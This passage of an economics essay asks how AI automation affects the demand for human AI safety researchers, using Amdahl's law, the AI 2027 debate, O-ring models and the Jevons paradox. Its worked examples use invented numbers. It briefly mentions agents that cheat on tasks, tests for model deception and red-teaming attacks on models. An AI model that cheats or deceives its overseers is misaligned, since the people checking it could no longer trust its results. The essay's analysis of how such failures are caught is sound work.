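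Both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. The rate at which AI labor becomes cheaper accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

In the model, another researcher adds more than one unit only while the human-only share of tasks is larger than the researchers' share of all labor. At the baseline rates, with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed staff, the human-only share falls by about 69 percent a year, while the researchers' share falls by about 60 percent a year once AI labor far outnumbers them. Another researcher would therefore eventually stop adding more than one unit, as in the lower rows of the table. However, the difference between the two rates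 is far too small to be confident in, given how uncertain both are.

The assumption about task length also fits safety research badly. In the 100-hour project, AI takes over the coding, which takes 50 hours, and leaves the researcher to choose the question and design, which takes only 20. If tasks stay with humans because they require judgment, a longer time horizon does little to predict when AI will take them over. METR's test tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which the tasks that most safety researchers expect to keep lack. The longest test task in Tadepalli's sample took people 18.5 hours.

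The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It assumes that some human-only tasks always remain, so it can't describe fully automated research.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The best-known argument about Amdahl's law and AI concerns full automation. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimated that people working without AI tools would need well over a century to develop superintelligence, but that AI would shorten this to a few years. The group expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 5 once it matched the best human coders at any coding task, by a factor of 25 once it matched the best researchers, and eventually by a factor of 2,000.

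In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, the user snewman objected that such speedups leave almost no room for tasks that AI can't speed up. For research to go 25 times as fast, those tasks have to take less than 4 percent of the original time. For it to go 2,000 times as fast, they have to take less than 0.05 percent, which is one hour in a researcher's working year. Besides running experiments, developing a model involves collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and many other activities. If there are 200 of these, each at least 0.1 percent of the work, and AI can't speed up ten of them, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

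The AI Futures Project had already answered a simpler version of this objection, arguing that AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research even if nobody ran the experiments any faster. This is a fair point about Amdahl's formula, which is based on hours spent and leaves out how much each hour achieves. However, snewman doubted that better choices could compensate for every bottleneck, and expected AI to become good at running experiments long before it became good at choosing them.

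Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed snewman's mind by pointing out that the scenario defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as one that beats people at whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck. No slow human tasks are therefore left by the time the 25-fold speedup arrives. Greenblatt also argued that even if AI were only as good as people at the ten difficult activities, it would do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

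In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), snewman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but added that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach. The remaining disagreement was over how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether AI could get around fixed supplies of computing power and data.

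One commenter guessed that much better judgment and flawless execution could make a fixed budget of computing power for experiments more than 100 times as useful. The commenter reasoned that the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using computing power than the best, so an AI that was better than the best by twice that gap would gain another factor of 100. This extrapolates far beyond any human researcher, and the commenter conceded that it looked aggressive. Another argument was that a laboratory with 300 mediocre researchers who thought 100 times more slowly would surely make much less progress with the same chips, so many excellent and fast researchers should make much more. That is a persuasive reason to expect a gain, but it doesn't establish how large the gain would be.

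Greenblatt's point about definitions is correct, but it helps less than it seems to in deciding whether to hire. If AI beats people at every research task, humans no longer limit the speedup, and another human researcher adds almost nothing. In the earlier table, the researcher would add one unit to an output of 10,000. Until then, Amdahl's law still applies and researchers are scarce and valuable. The debate did not resolve how long that period will last.

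Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, gave a reason to expect a short one. Coding tasks that take months also lack easily checked intermediate results, so they may be nearly as hard to automate as tasks that call for judgment. AI would then become able to do both at about the same time. The share of tasks AI can do in the table would jump from around the middle to nearly 100 percent, and researchers would spend little time near the peak. If judgment lags years behind coding, as snewman expected, they would spend much longer there.

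### Limits to parallel research

Removing people from the pipeline also wouldn't make it infinitely fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is nearly worthless.

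Standard growth models allow for some duplicated research effort. In Tadepalli's, for example, doubling research effort may less than double the speed of progress. But with enough researchers, progress in these models can still be arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds.

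In his alternative, useful research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard predictions hold. If it improves more slowly, an intelligence explosion would be delayed, and if it improves slowly enough, faster growth would never turn into an explosion.

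Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't be split up without limit. Experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and researchers must share results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and exchange complete records, but he expects this to raise the limit once rather than remove it.

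The first reason applies to the 100-hour project if, for example, 10 of the 50 hours of coding and experiments are spent waiting for a model to train, and no agent can shorten the wait. With agents ten times as fast at the other tasks they can do, the project then takes 37 hours instead of 28, and its maximum speedup falls from 5 to 3.3. The wait doesn't change the number of projects a researcher can complete in a year, because nobody has to watch the training run.

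The second reason could reduce the value of a human researcher, because AI labor makes people scarce only if the team can use it. The earlier table is based on 9,900 units of AI labor. If the team could usefully coordinate only 900 of them, another researcher would add 1 unit instead of 30 when AI can do 90 percent of the tasks.

On the other hand, people may be valuable to such a team because they make different mistakes from the AIs. Trammell notes that copies of the same AI system share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Tadepalli's model leaves this out, since it treats a human and an AI as interchangeable on any task both can do. The difference could matter a good deal in safety research, where a hundred copies of a model that all overlook the same flaw in a test for deception are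 less useful than a few copies and one person who notices it.

According to Trammell, researchers have barely studied how much parallel work AI research can absorb. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed period and recording when additional agents start to repeat one another's work. Adding a human researcher to some of the groups would also show what a person contributes when AI labor is no longer scarce.

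## O-ring models: when one weak step spoils the result

Bottleneck models mostly describe the quantity of research, not its quality. O-ring models describe work in which one mistake can make the finished product worthless. In research, an unnoticed scoring error can do this, and doing the other tasks faster won't repair it. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-ring seals malfunctioned in the cold.

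### Small errors over many steps

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the model to explain why productivity differs so much between countries. Production consists of n tasks. The quality of a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that can be expected to survive it. A q of 0.95 may mean that the worker ruins the product 5 percent of the time, or that the worker always takes 5 percent off its value. If mistakes in different tasks are independent, the qualities multiply:

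expected output = maximum output × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In a project of ten steps, a quality of 0.99 at every step preserves 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, of the value. A quality of 0.9 preserves 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Lowering the quality of each step by 9 percent therefore lowers the value of the result by 61 percent.

The same arithmetic limits how long a project an AI system can finish alone. If each step either succeeds or ruins the project, the chance of success falls below one half after seven steps at a quality of 0.9, and after 69 steps at 0.99. A system that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 can therefore attempt projects about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

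Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality within one production chain, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Tadepalli instead assumes that all the labor on a task adds up. That is plausible for running experiments, but Kremer's assumption fits better for judging whether a surprising result is real.

When qualities multiply, improving one step is worth more if the other steps are good. Suppose a researcher raises the quality of one step in a ten-step project from 0.9 to 0.95. If the other nine steps have a quality of 0.9, the project gains 1.9 percent of its maximum value. If agents do those steps at 0.99, it gains 4.6 percent. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), Autor applied this idea to automation, arguing that the remaining human steps become more valuable when machines make other steps more reliable, cheaper or faster.

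In Kremer's model, halving the quality of two tasks cuts output by 75 percent and reduces the value of improving any other task by the same proportion. A team whose experiments and analysis are both unreliable would therefore gain little from hiring someone with excellent research ideas.

Kremer's model also implies that if workers can detect mistakes along the way and discard spoiled products, the most skilled should work on the last stages, where a mistake wastes the most earlier work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands.

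In research, cheap AI weakens this argument. Repeating the 80 hours of AI work in the 100-hour project costs $320, compared with $12,000 when people did it. A late mistake is therefore no longer expensive if someone catches it, though it can still be if nobody does.

### What people do with the time that AI frees

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds machines to Kremer's model. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and spending more time on a task raises its quality. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

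The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the model using a worker with *h* hours and *n* tasks. The worker spends *h/n* hours on each task, and each hour raises that task's quality by *a*. Machines then take over *k* of the tasks at a fixed quality *θ*.

output before automation = (a·h/n)^n

output after automation = θ^k · (a·h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Comparing the two shows that partial automation raises output whenever

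θ > (a·h/n) · ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The first factor on the right is the worker's old quality, and the second is less than 1. So output can rise even if the machine is worse at the task than the worker was.

### An example with three tasks

This simplified example uses invented numbers and doesn't come from the paper. A project has three tasks: choosing the question, running the experiment and checking the result. One researcher has one unit of time, and the quality of each task they do equals the time they spend on it. A machine can do any task at quality θ, and for now it costs nothing.

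| Tasks automated | Output | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/27 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| One | θ/4 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Two | θ² | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.810 |
| All three | θ³ | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.729 |

Automating one task is worthwhile once θ passes 4/27, or about 0.15, even though the researcher was doing that task at a quality of 0.33. Between 0.25 and 1, it is best to automate two tasks and leave the third to the researcher. At a θ of 0.5, for instance, automating two tasks gives an output of 0.25, twice as much as automating all three.

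Gans and Goldfarb derive three results from their model, which all appear in the example if the machine has a cost. Suppose θ is 0.5 and each automated task costs 0.1 units of output. Automating one task leaves 0.025, which is less than the 0.037 the researcher produces alone, so a team that tests the machine on one task at a time would reject it every time. But automating two tasks leaves 0.05, which is better than no automation. This illustrates their first result, that the value of automating one task depends on which others the team automates, so comparing people and machines task by task is incomplete.

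Their second result is that adoption can be sudden even if machines improve smoothly. At the same cost, the team automates nothing until θ reaches about 0.49, and then automates two tasks at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion from a different model, in which firms can hand AI a "chain" of neighboring steps. AI may then be given a step that people do better because it lies between two steps that AI does. A safety team that automates an experiment and its write-up could also hand over the analysis in between for this reason.

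The third result is that labor income can rise under partial automation, because good machines make the remaining human task more valuable. With two tasks automated, the researcher adds the difference between θ² and θ³:

researcher's contribution = θ²(1 − θ)

This is 0.125 when θ is 0.5, peaks at 0.148 when θ is 2/3, then falls to 0.081 at 0.9 and to zero at 1. The researcher's value therefore rises and then falls as AI gets better, even though the researcher keeps the same task throughout. In Tadepalli's model, it rose and fell as AI became able to do more of the tasks. The share of output that depends on the researcher is 1 − θ, which falls steadily as θ rises.

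Although the decline in value is gradual, the researcher may lose the job suddenly. A commenter on *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* summed up the message to office workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." If the researcher costs 0.05 units more than a machine would on the last task, the team has reason to keep the researcher only until θ reaches about 0.94.

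Pay could fall before that point. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans notes that when full automation becomes credible, a worker may contribute more while the employer has a better alternative to keeping them. In the example, a team that loses its researcher keeps half its output when θ is 0.5 and 90 percent when θ is 0.9, so the researcher has much less bargaining power at the higher θ.

### Does more time keep improving the work?

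The example favors automation because the researcher starts with far too little time. Tripling the time for a task triples its quality, so freeing time raises output a lot. If the researcher could do each task at a quality of 0.9 with a third of the time, and quality could not exceed 1, output without automation would be 0.73. The machine would then need a θ of at least 0.73, rather than 0.15, to be worth using on even one task.

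Real research tasks probably differ in this respect. In the 100-hour project, the researcher could spend the 80 freed hours on the question and the design, but 100 hours of work are unlikely to make a question five times as good as 20 hours would. Reading an agent's transcripts for signs that it cheated may stay useful for much longer, because there are so many of them.

Once extra time no longer improves a project, the researcher can start another, and employment again depends on how many projects the funder wants. The focus mechanism can keep people busy without adding any, but only if somebody will pay for better projects.

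### The trouble with averaging exposure

Many forecasts of job losses start from an exposure index, which measures the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or speed up. According to a well-known 2023 estimate, language models could affect at least 10 percent of tasks for about 80 percent of American workers. Gans and Goldfarb argue that indices that add up task-level risks linearly overstate displacement when tasks are complements. In the three-task example with free machines and a θ of 0.5, an index might rate the job as 67 percent automated, but the researcher still works full time and output is almost seven times as high as before.

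This criticism applies only while the person has something left to do. When AI takes over the last of a job's 20 tasks, an exposure index rises from 95 to 100 percent, but the worker is no longer needed. Employers also have more reason to automate that last task. If a researcher costs $150 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, automating the only remaining task saves the full $300,000, whereas automating one of several leaves the team still paying it. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* therefore considers jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, more at risk than management consulting, even though consultants score higher on exposure.

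On a safety team, a person who only writes prompts to test a model's safeguards is closer to the truck driver. A research lead, who chooses questions, designs tests, judges results and trains others, is closer to the consultant. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, adds that linked tasks can protect the top job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. The O-ring argument can therefore hold for the research lead without implying that the prompt writer's job is safe.

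### Discovery depends on the best attempt

Multiplying qualities makes sense within one project, but a research field includes many projects, and researchers can ignore most of the failures. In *Science is a strong-link problem*, Adam Mastroianni distinguishes weak-link problems, such as food safety, where the overall result depends on the worst part, from strong-link problems, such as music, where it depends on the best part because listeners can ignore the songs they dislike.

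Mastroianni argues that science is a strong-link problem because good theories survive and bad ones, such as phlogiston, eventually drop out. He therefore objects to peer review, since reviewers who try to stop bad research also reject novel and risky work. By his figures, peer review takes about 15,000 years of work annually.

If he is right about discovery, cheap AI can replace people in that work even when its average output is poor. Suppose a human project costs $15,000 and has a 10 percent chance of a valuable discovery, while an AI project costs $400 (100 hours at $4 an hour) and has a 1 percent chance. For $15,000, a funder can buy 37 AI projects, which together have a 31 percent chance of at least one discovery. Paying for computing power for experiments would reduce the number of projects. In this example quantity substitutes for quality, which Kremer's model rules out within a chain.

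Somebody still has to recognize the discovery. If a reviewer accepts every sound result and 5 percent of the unsound ones, only about one in six accepted results is sound. A better reviewer, who accepts only 0.5 percent of the unsound ones, raises that share to two in three. Adding an hour of human review per project reduces the number of projects the same budget can fund from 37 to 27, and the chance of a discovery from 31 to 24 percent, but the review is worthwhile if the team intends to rely on what it finds.

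Bad research also does more damage than bad music when people act on it. A reader of Mastroianni's essay objected that science also answers many small practical questions, and that average quality matters for these. The reader mentioned a doctor who complains about the weak evidence behind commonly prescribed drugs. The fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism did great harm even though better research refuted it. In AI safety, a false claim that a monitoring method catches deception could lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

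Both views can hold at different levels. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents a growth model in which the weakest inputs limit production, while the most productive final goods matter most. Research could work similarly, with the quality of each step multiplying within a project and projects competing with one another. If each step in a ten-step pipeline has a 90 percent chance of being done correctly and any mistake ruins the project, 100 exploratory projects yield about 35 sound ones, which may be enough. A company that uses the same pipeline once to decide whether a model is safe has a 65 percent chance of getting an unsound answer.

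### Which safety tasks are which

The search for new training methods, or for hypotheses about how a model works internally, is mostly a strong-link problem. A team with a good test can try hundreds of ideas and discard nearly all of them. As cheap AI agents generate more ideas, they compete directly with researchers who mainly contribute many ordinary ones, while researchers who can pick the few worth pursuing become more valuable.

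Red-teaming, in which people or agents try to make a model misbehave, is a strong-link problem when the goal is to find one successful attack, because failed attempts do no harm. It becomes a weak-link problem when the goal is to show that no serious attack remains, since that claim is only as reliable as the least explored part of the search. Agents can take over much of the attacking, while people become more important for identifying what the agents haven't tried.

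Assurance, or showing that a system is safe enough to use, is the clearest weak-link case. The test has to bring out the model's real abilities, the scoring has to measure the right behavior, and the conditions of use have to resemble those of the test. A failure in any of these can invalidate the conclusion, however well the team did the rest. For this work, it makes sense to hire for the weakest step, even if the new hire wouldn't increase the number of studies the team publishes. One excellent reviewer may also be more useful than several average ones if each reviewer handles a different part of the argument.

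The O-ring logic no longer applies when safeguards back each other up. Kremer gives the example of two pilots, one of whom takes over if the other fails. The more skilled one pilot is, the less valuable the other's skill becomes. Similarly, better AI directly reduces the value of a human backup.

For example, a person might check each of an agent's ten steps and catch 80 percent of its mistakes. If the agent's quality is 0.9 per step, the check raises the chance of a sound result from 35 to 82 percent. If it is 0.99, the chance rises from 90 to 98 percent. The gain falls from 47 percentage points to 8, but the check still removes about four-fifths of the risk of an unsound result. An 8-point gain may not be worth a salary in an exploratory study, but it could be worth far more than the 47-point gain when the result informs the release of a model that could cause a disaster.

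These figures depend on the person catching mistakes that the agent misses. A differently trained AI system could also be a suitable backup reviewer, but a second copy of the same agent may miss the same mistakes.

The number of reviewers a team needs also depends on which cases the AI leaves to them. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which studies automated governance reviews, warns that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of the cases that ten reviewers used to handle, but the other 10 percent took up 40 percent of their time. The team still needs four reviewers rather than one, and they will spend all their time on difficult cases.

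## When cheaper research means more researchers

The number of people a research field employs depends on how many projects it takes on and how many hours each one needs. AI cuts the hours, but it also makes projects cheaper, so funders may fund more of them. Whether they fund enough to keep everyone employed is a version of a question the English economist William Stanley Jevons asked about coal in 1865.

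### Jevons on coal

In Jevons's time, many people hoped that better engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal last longer. Jevons called this "a confusion of ideas" (Angelo, 2026, *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*). He expected efficient engines to make the country burn more coal. Missemer (2012) notes that Jevons's book on the subject is now known mainly for this idea, which economists also call the rebound effect.

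Jevons reasoned that an industry's coal use equals the number of factories multiplied by the coal each one burns. If furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise, new capital comes in, the price of iron falls and people buy more of it. He reported that in Scotland the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its old level, and the industry's total coal use then rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Fuel savings can't have been the only reason, because Britain was also building railways.

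A *Jevons effect* occurs when using an input more efficiently raises its total use. This happens only if demand for the product grows enough to outweigh the saving, which depends on the *price elasticity of demand* (ε), the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a furnace is improved so that it needs a third as much coal per ton of iron. If coal were the only cost, the price of iron would fall by two-thirds, and total coal use would rise if ε were above 1. If coal is only half the cost, the price falls by one-third, and coal use rises only if ε is above about 2.7.

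Jevons thought the same held for labor. He argued that machines put people out of work at first, but that demand for the cheaper products eventually creates more jobs than before. His example was seamstresses, who earned more after the sewing machine arrived. He conceded that coal use might not rise within a single branch of industry, but expected growth in other branches to make up for it. If jobs follow the same pattern, growth in other branches may do little to help someone who trained for the one that shrinks.

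### More projects, fewer people

A funder can easily buy more research while employing fewer researchers. Suppose AI takes over a share p of the hours in a project, and the cost of the project falls from c₀ to c₁. If ε is the same at every price, the number of projects grows by a factor of (c₀/c₁)^ε, and each one needs only 1 − p times as many human hours. Total human hours therefore change by the factor

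(1 − p) · (c₀/c₁)^ε

This is an original calculation, not a published result. It assumes that salaries stay the same and that people spend as long on the thousandth project as on the first.

In the 100-hour project, p is 0.8. Suppose the AI work costs 10 percent of the project's old total, or $1,500. That is more than the $320 used earlier and leaves room for failed runs. The researcher's 20 hours cost another $3,000, so the price falls from $15,000 to $4,500, or 0.3c₀. The funder started with 200 projects a year, ten researchers and a budget of $3 million.

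| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Projects per year | Change in headcount | Researchers | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 365 | × 0.37 | 3.7 | $1.6 million |
| 1 | 667 | × 0.67 | 6.7 | $3 million |
| 1.34 | 1,000 | × 1 | 10 | $4.5 million |
| 2 | 2,222 | × 2.2 | 22 | $10 million |

The number of projects rises in every row, but the number of researchers rises only if ε is above about 1.34. The general formula for this break-even point is

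break-even ε = ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln(c₀/c₁)

Cheaper research leads to more human researchers only if funders' price elasticity of demand for research is above a threshold. That threshold would be exactly 1 if AI were free. It is 1.07 if AI costs $4 per human hour replaced, 3.2 at $75, and about 29 at $140. No plausible funder's demand would be elastic enough to reach 29.

With a fixed budget, ε is 1, because the funder spends the same total whatever a project costs. Headcount then falls by a third, since $1 million of the $3 million moves from salaries to AI and the computing power it runs on. To keep all ten researchers, the funder has to pay their old salaries plus $1.5 million for AI. In practice, then, a Jevons effect on researchers depends on whether anyone will spend substantially more in total on research after it becomes cheaper.

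Fourie's model of a laboratory, in which teams often grew, passes this test by assumption. Its benchmark amounts to an ε of 2.5.

The break-even ε also rises as AI takes over more of the work. If AI keeps costing $18.75 per hour replaced, as in the table, the break-even ε is 1.2 when AI does half the hours, 1.7 at 95 percent and 2.3 at 99 percent. It rises because human hours shrink toward zero, while the price can't fall below what the AI costs. Any expense that AI doesn't reduce raises it further. If every project also needs $5,000 of computing power for its experiments, before and after automation, the break-even ε for the 80-hour case rises from 1.34 to about 2.2.

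### When demand fills up

The table treats ε as a constant, but it changed a great deal in the industries with the longest records. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) uses two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more before higher productivity began to reduce employment. Bessen attributes this shift to demand, which was highly elastic at first and became much less so once people had most of the cloth, steel and cars they wanted.

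Cloth illustrates how elastic demand has to be. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that the number of factory weaving jobs increased during the 19th century, despite the 98 percent fall in labor per yard mentioned earlier. For jobs to increase when each yard took 2 percent of the labor, factories had to sell more than 50 times as much cloth.

The increase in factory jobs somewhat overstates how much the machines raised employment, because factories were also taking work from people who wove by hand. Steele and Cruz describe artisan weavers losing out to less skilled power-loom workers, who earned half as much as the artisans had. Factory wages eventually rose sharply, but according to Bessen they first stagnated for decades, until the new technical skills and the training for them were standardized. In the three decades before 2015, American manufacturing lost 5 million jobs,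 although growth in other occupations offset the loss.

The funder example shows how one technology can first add jobs and then remove them. Suppose the funder orders 200 projects when each costs $15,000, and 40 more for every $1,000 the price falls. Suppose also that AI is free. These numbers are invented, and the straight-line demand is a simplification rather than Bessen's own model.

| Human hours per project | Price | ε at that price | Projects per year | Researchers |
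|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $15,000 | 3 | 200 | 10 |
| 67 | $10,000 | 1 | 400 | 13.3 |
| 33 | $5,000 | 0.33 | 600 | 10 |
| 20 | $3,000 | 0.18 | 680 | 6.8 |

Employment grows by a third while demand is elastic, peaks when ε has fallen to 1, and then declines even though the funder orders more projects than ever. A team at the peak has just seen its staff grow as AI took over a third of its hours, and could easily expect that growth to continue. If AI takes over all 80 hours at once, the team shrinks from ten people to 6.8 without growing first, even though demand looked very elastic at the start. The effects of small price cuts are therefore weak evidence of how a large one will affect employment.

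### Bank tellers

Bessen also gives the best-known modern example of automation that didn't destroy jobs, the automated teller machine (ATM). ATMs took over much of what bank tellers did, such as dispensing cash and accepting deposits. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Tellers also spent more of their time selling financial products and getting to know customers.

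These figures are less favorable than people who repeat them tend to assume. To keep the same number of urban tellers at 13 per branch, banks would have needed 54 percent more urban branches. They opened only 43 percent more, so urban teller jobs fell by about 7 percent. That is still a remarkably small loss, given that ATMs did the core of the job. Deregulation at the time also encouraged banks to open branches, as David Autor notes in a passage quoted in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026).

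Teller numbers then fell, starting at about the time the story became popular. According to Oks, there were 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. ATMs were already everywhere by then, and he attributes the decline to smartphones, which let customers bank without visiting a branch. Branches per person peaked in 2009 and have fallen by nearly 30 percent. The Richmond Fed, part of the American central bank, also finds that branch closures spiked as mobile and online banking became common.

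Counts that include part-time tellers are higher but also show a decline. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a fall of nearly 30 percent since 2010, with job postings down by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile, *Tellers*, lists 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects a further 13 percent fall by 2035. The bureau expects fewer branches and fewer tellers in each, partly because newer ATMs can do tasks such as issuing debit cards.

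Bank customers still wanted to deposit checks, but they no longer wanted to do it in a branch. This differs from the case of cloth, where demand became saturated. The headcount formula omits this kind of change because it assumes that people keep buying the same product and only its price changes. Oks concludes that automating tasks within an existing way of working rarely eliminates the workers, and that larger job losses come when a technology makes that way of working unnecessary. One case can't establish a general rule, but it is a good reason to follow teller employment past 2004.

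Vanguard's chief economist draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history in Fortune (2026). Mobile banking also created work for cybersecurity analysts, digital product managers and payment engineers. He expects AI to create new products and industries, so he thinks widespread job loss is unlikely. He may be right about the economy as a whole, but bank tellers need only a high school diploma and short training, and few of them could have become payment engineers.

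### Radiologists and programmers

Radiologists are a common example because AI was applied to their work early. Bessen wrote in 2015 that computers could already diagnose breast cancer from X-rays and predict survival at least as well as the average radiologist. *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, an Arachne Mag essay that argues against fears of AI job loss, states that employment of radiologists, translators and software engineers has grown since the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020. It quotes Jack Karsten of Georgetown University, who says that AI increases both the work radiologists can do and the demand for it.

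The essay gives no employment figures for these occupations, so the size of the growth is unclear. Growth alone wouldn't establish a Jevons effect either. An aging population needs more scans whether or not AI reads them, and hospitals may keep radiologists because somebody has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Evidence for a Jevons effect would have to show that AI made scans cheaper or faster and that doctors ordered more of them as a result.

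The evidence for programmers is more detailed, but mixed. Steele and Cruz report a study by Demirci and colleagues in which freelance job postings in writing and programming fell by about 21 percent. Permanent jobs could still grow, since freelancers may be the easiest to replace because they are often hired for one well-defined piece of work. Stanford research that Angelo cites found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen 13 percent since 2022, mostly because companies hired fewer young people rather than firing them.

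AI may not have caused even the fall in entry-level hiring. Remote work, which spread slightly earlier than generative AI, makes it harder to train juniors. Steele and Cruz describe work by Lambert and Schindler, who studied job postings and new hires in four countries and found that remote work explained the fall better than AI did. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home tend to be the jobs AI can do, with a correlation of 0.7.

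Another study that Steele and Cruz summarize seems to favor the optimists. Among nearly 22,000 firms, those that spent the most on AI increased their headcount by 10.2 percent over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. But these firms spent an average of only $33 per employee per month on AI. Steele and Cruz doubt that so little money caused so much hiring, and it seems more likely that growing firms buy more software of every kind.

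Much of this evidence also covers years before agents could carry out long programming tasks. It is much more informative about how employers responded to a coding assistant than about how they will respond to an agent that does 80 hours of a 100-hour project.

### The argument over knowledge work

In late 2025 and 2026, several writers applied Jevons's argument to office work in general. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, wrote that a Jevons paradox was "coming to knowledge work" (quoted in Willison 2025). Levie expects people to use AI mostly for work that nobody does today, such as software projects and contract reviews that would not otherwise have happened.

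This is a prediction about how much work gets done and how much AI it uses. It would be true in every row of the table of elasticities, including the one where the team shrinks from ten researchers to four.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, makes the stronger claim in the note that Angelo reports, where he applies the argument about coal to labor. As legal, accounting and consulting work becomes cheaper, Slok expects those markets to expand until they employ more people than before, which he calls the "Jevons employment effect". As evidence, he cites the fall in unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24, from 9.2 percent in September 2025 to 5.6 percent in March 2026, which he attributes to graduates starting their own companies.

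Angelo objects that a boom in startups isn't the same as law firms hiring more associates. He also gives a counterexample from accounting, one of the professions Slok uses as an example. Accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the industry as a whole grew, and the growth went to a smaller number of highly skilled accountants. On the other side, he cites a December 2025 Vanguard report that found jobs and real wages growing faster in the about 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labor market.

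Oks and Clay Wren disagree about how much more of this work people would want if it were cheaper. In an earlier essay that Arachne Mag quotes, Oks argues that demand for most things people produce is far more elastic than it seems, and that people from a few decades ago would be astonished by how much written material and legal services we consume. Wren replied that software may be like this, but legal document review and tax preparation are "bounded markets". A household, for example, files one tax return a year however cheap filing becomes.

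Arachne Mag argues that firms will sell new products instead of making the old ones with fewer people. Its main legal example is a contract-drafting tool from the law firm A&O Shearman, which hundreds of firms already use. The tool's adoption is good evidence of demand for cheap legal work, but not of demand for lawyers, since the customers are buying software.

Its surveys are more relevant. In one by Gartner, 20 percent of customer service leaders had reduced staff because of AI, while 55 percent had stable staffing and were serving more customers. In another, European firms that adopted AI became 4 percent more productive without cutting jobs. After a 4 percent gain, a firm needs only 4 percent more business to keep everyone busy, but if AI takes over 80 percent of the hours, the firm needs five times as much business as before.

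The more serious objection to Slok is that AI may do the added work too. In Jevons's example, a better engine still ran on coal, so more engines burned more coal. A reader of the Arachne Mag essay pointed out that human labor is like coal only as long as AI can't fully replace it. Otherwise, every new use of intelligence can rely on AI instead of people. Steele and Cruz state more formally that demand has to be price-elastic and technology must not substitute easily for labor.

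The headcount formula can hide this problem because it assumes that every added project gets the same 20 hours of human attention. At an ε of 2, the formula predicts that the team will grow from 200 projects to 2,222 and from ten researchers to 22. But a team with 2,222 projects might well give most of them less attention. If people still spend 20 hours on each of 200 projects but only two hours on each of the other 2,022, the team needs four researchers.

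Wren borrowed a comparison with trade that fits this case. As manufacturing moved to China, goods became cheaper and the world bought more of them, but other people did the extra work, so American factory workers bore concentrated losses. Arachne Mag rejects the analogy because China offered cheap labor, while AI is a technology. That distinction is hard to maintain for tasks that AI can do alone, since an agent that does a researcher's coding for $4 an hour affects the researcher's employment in the same way cheap labor would.

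### What would make demand for safety research elastic

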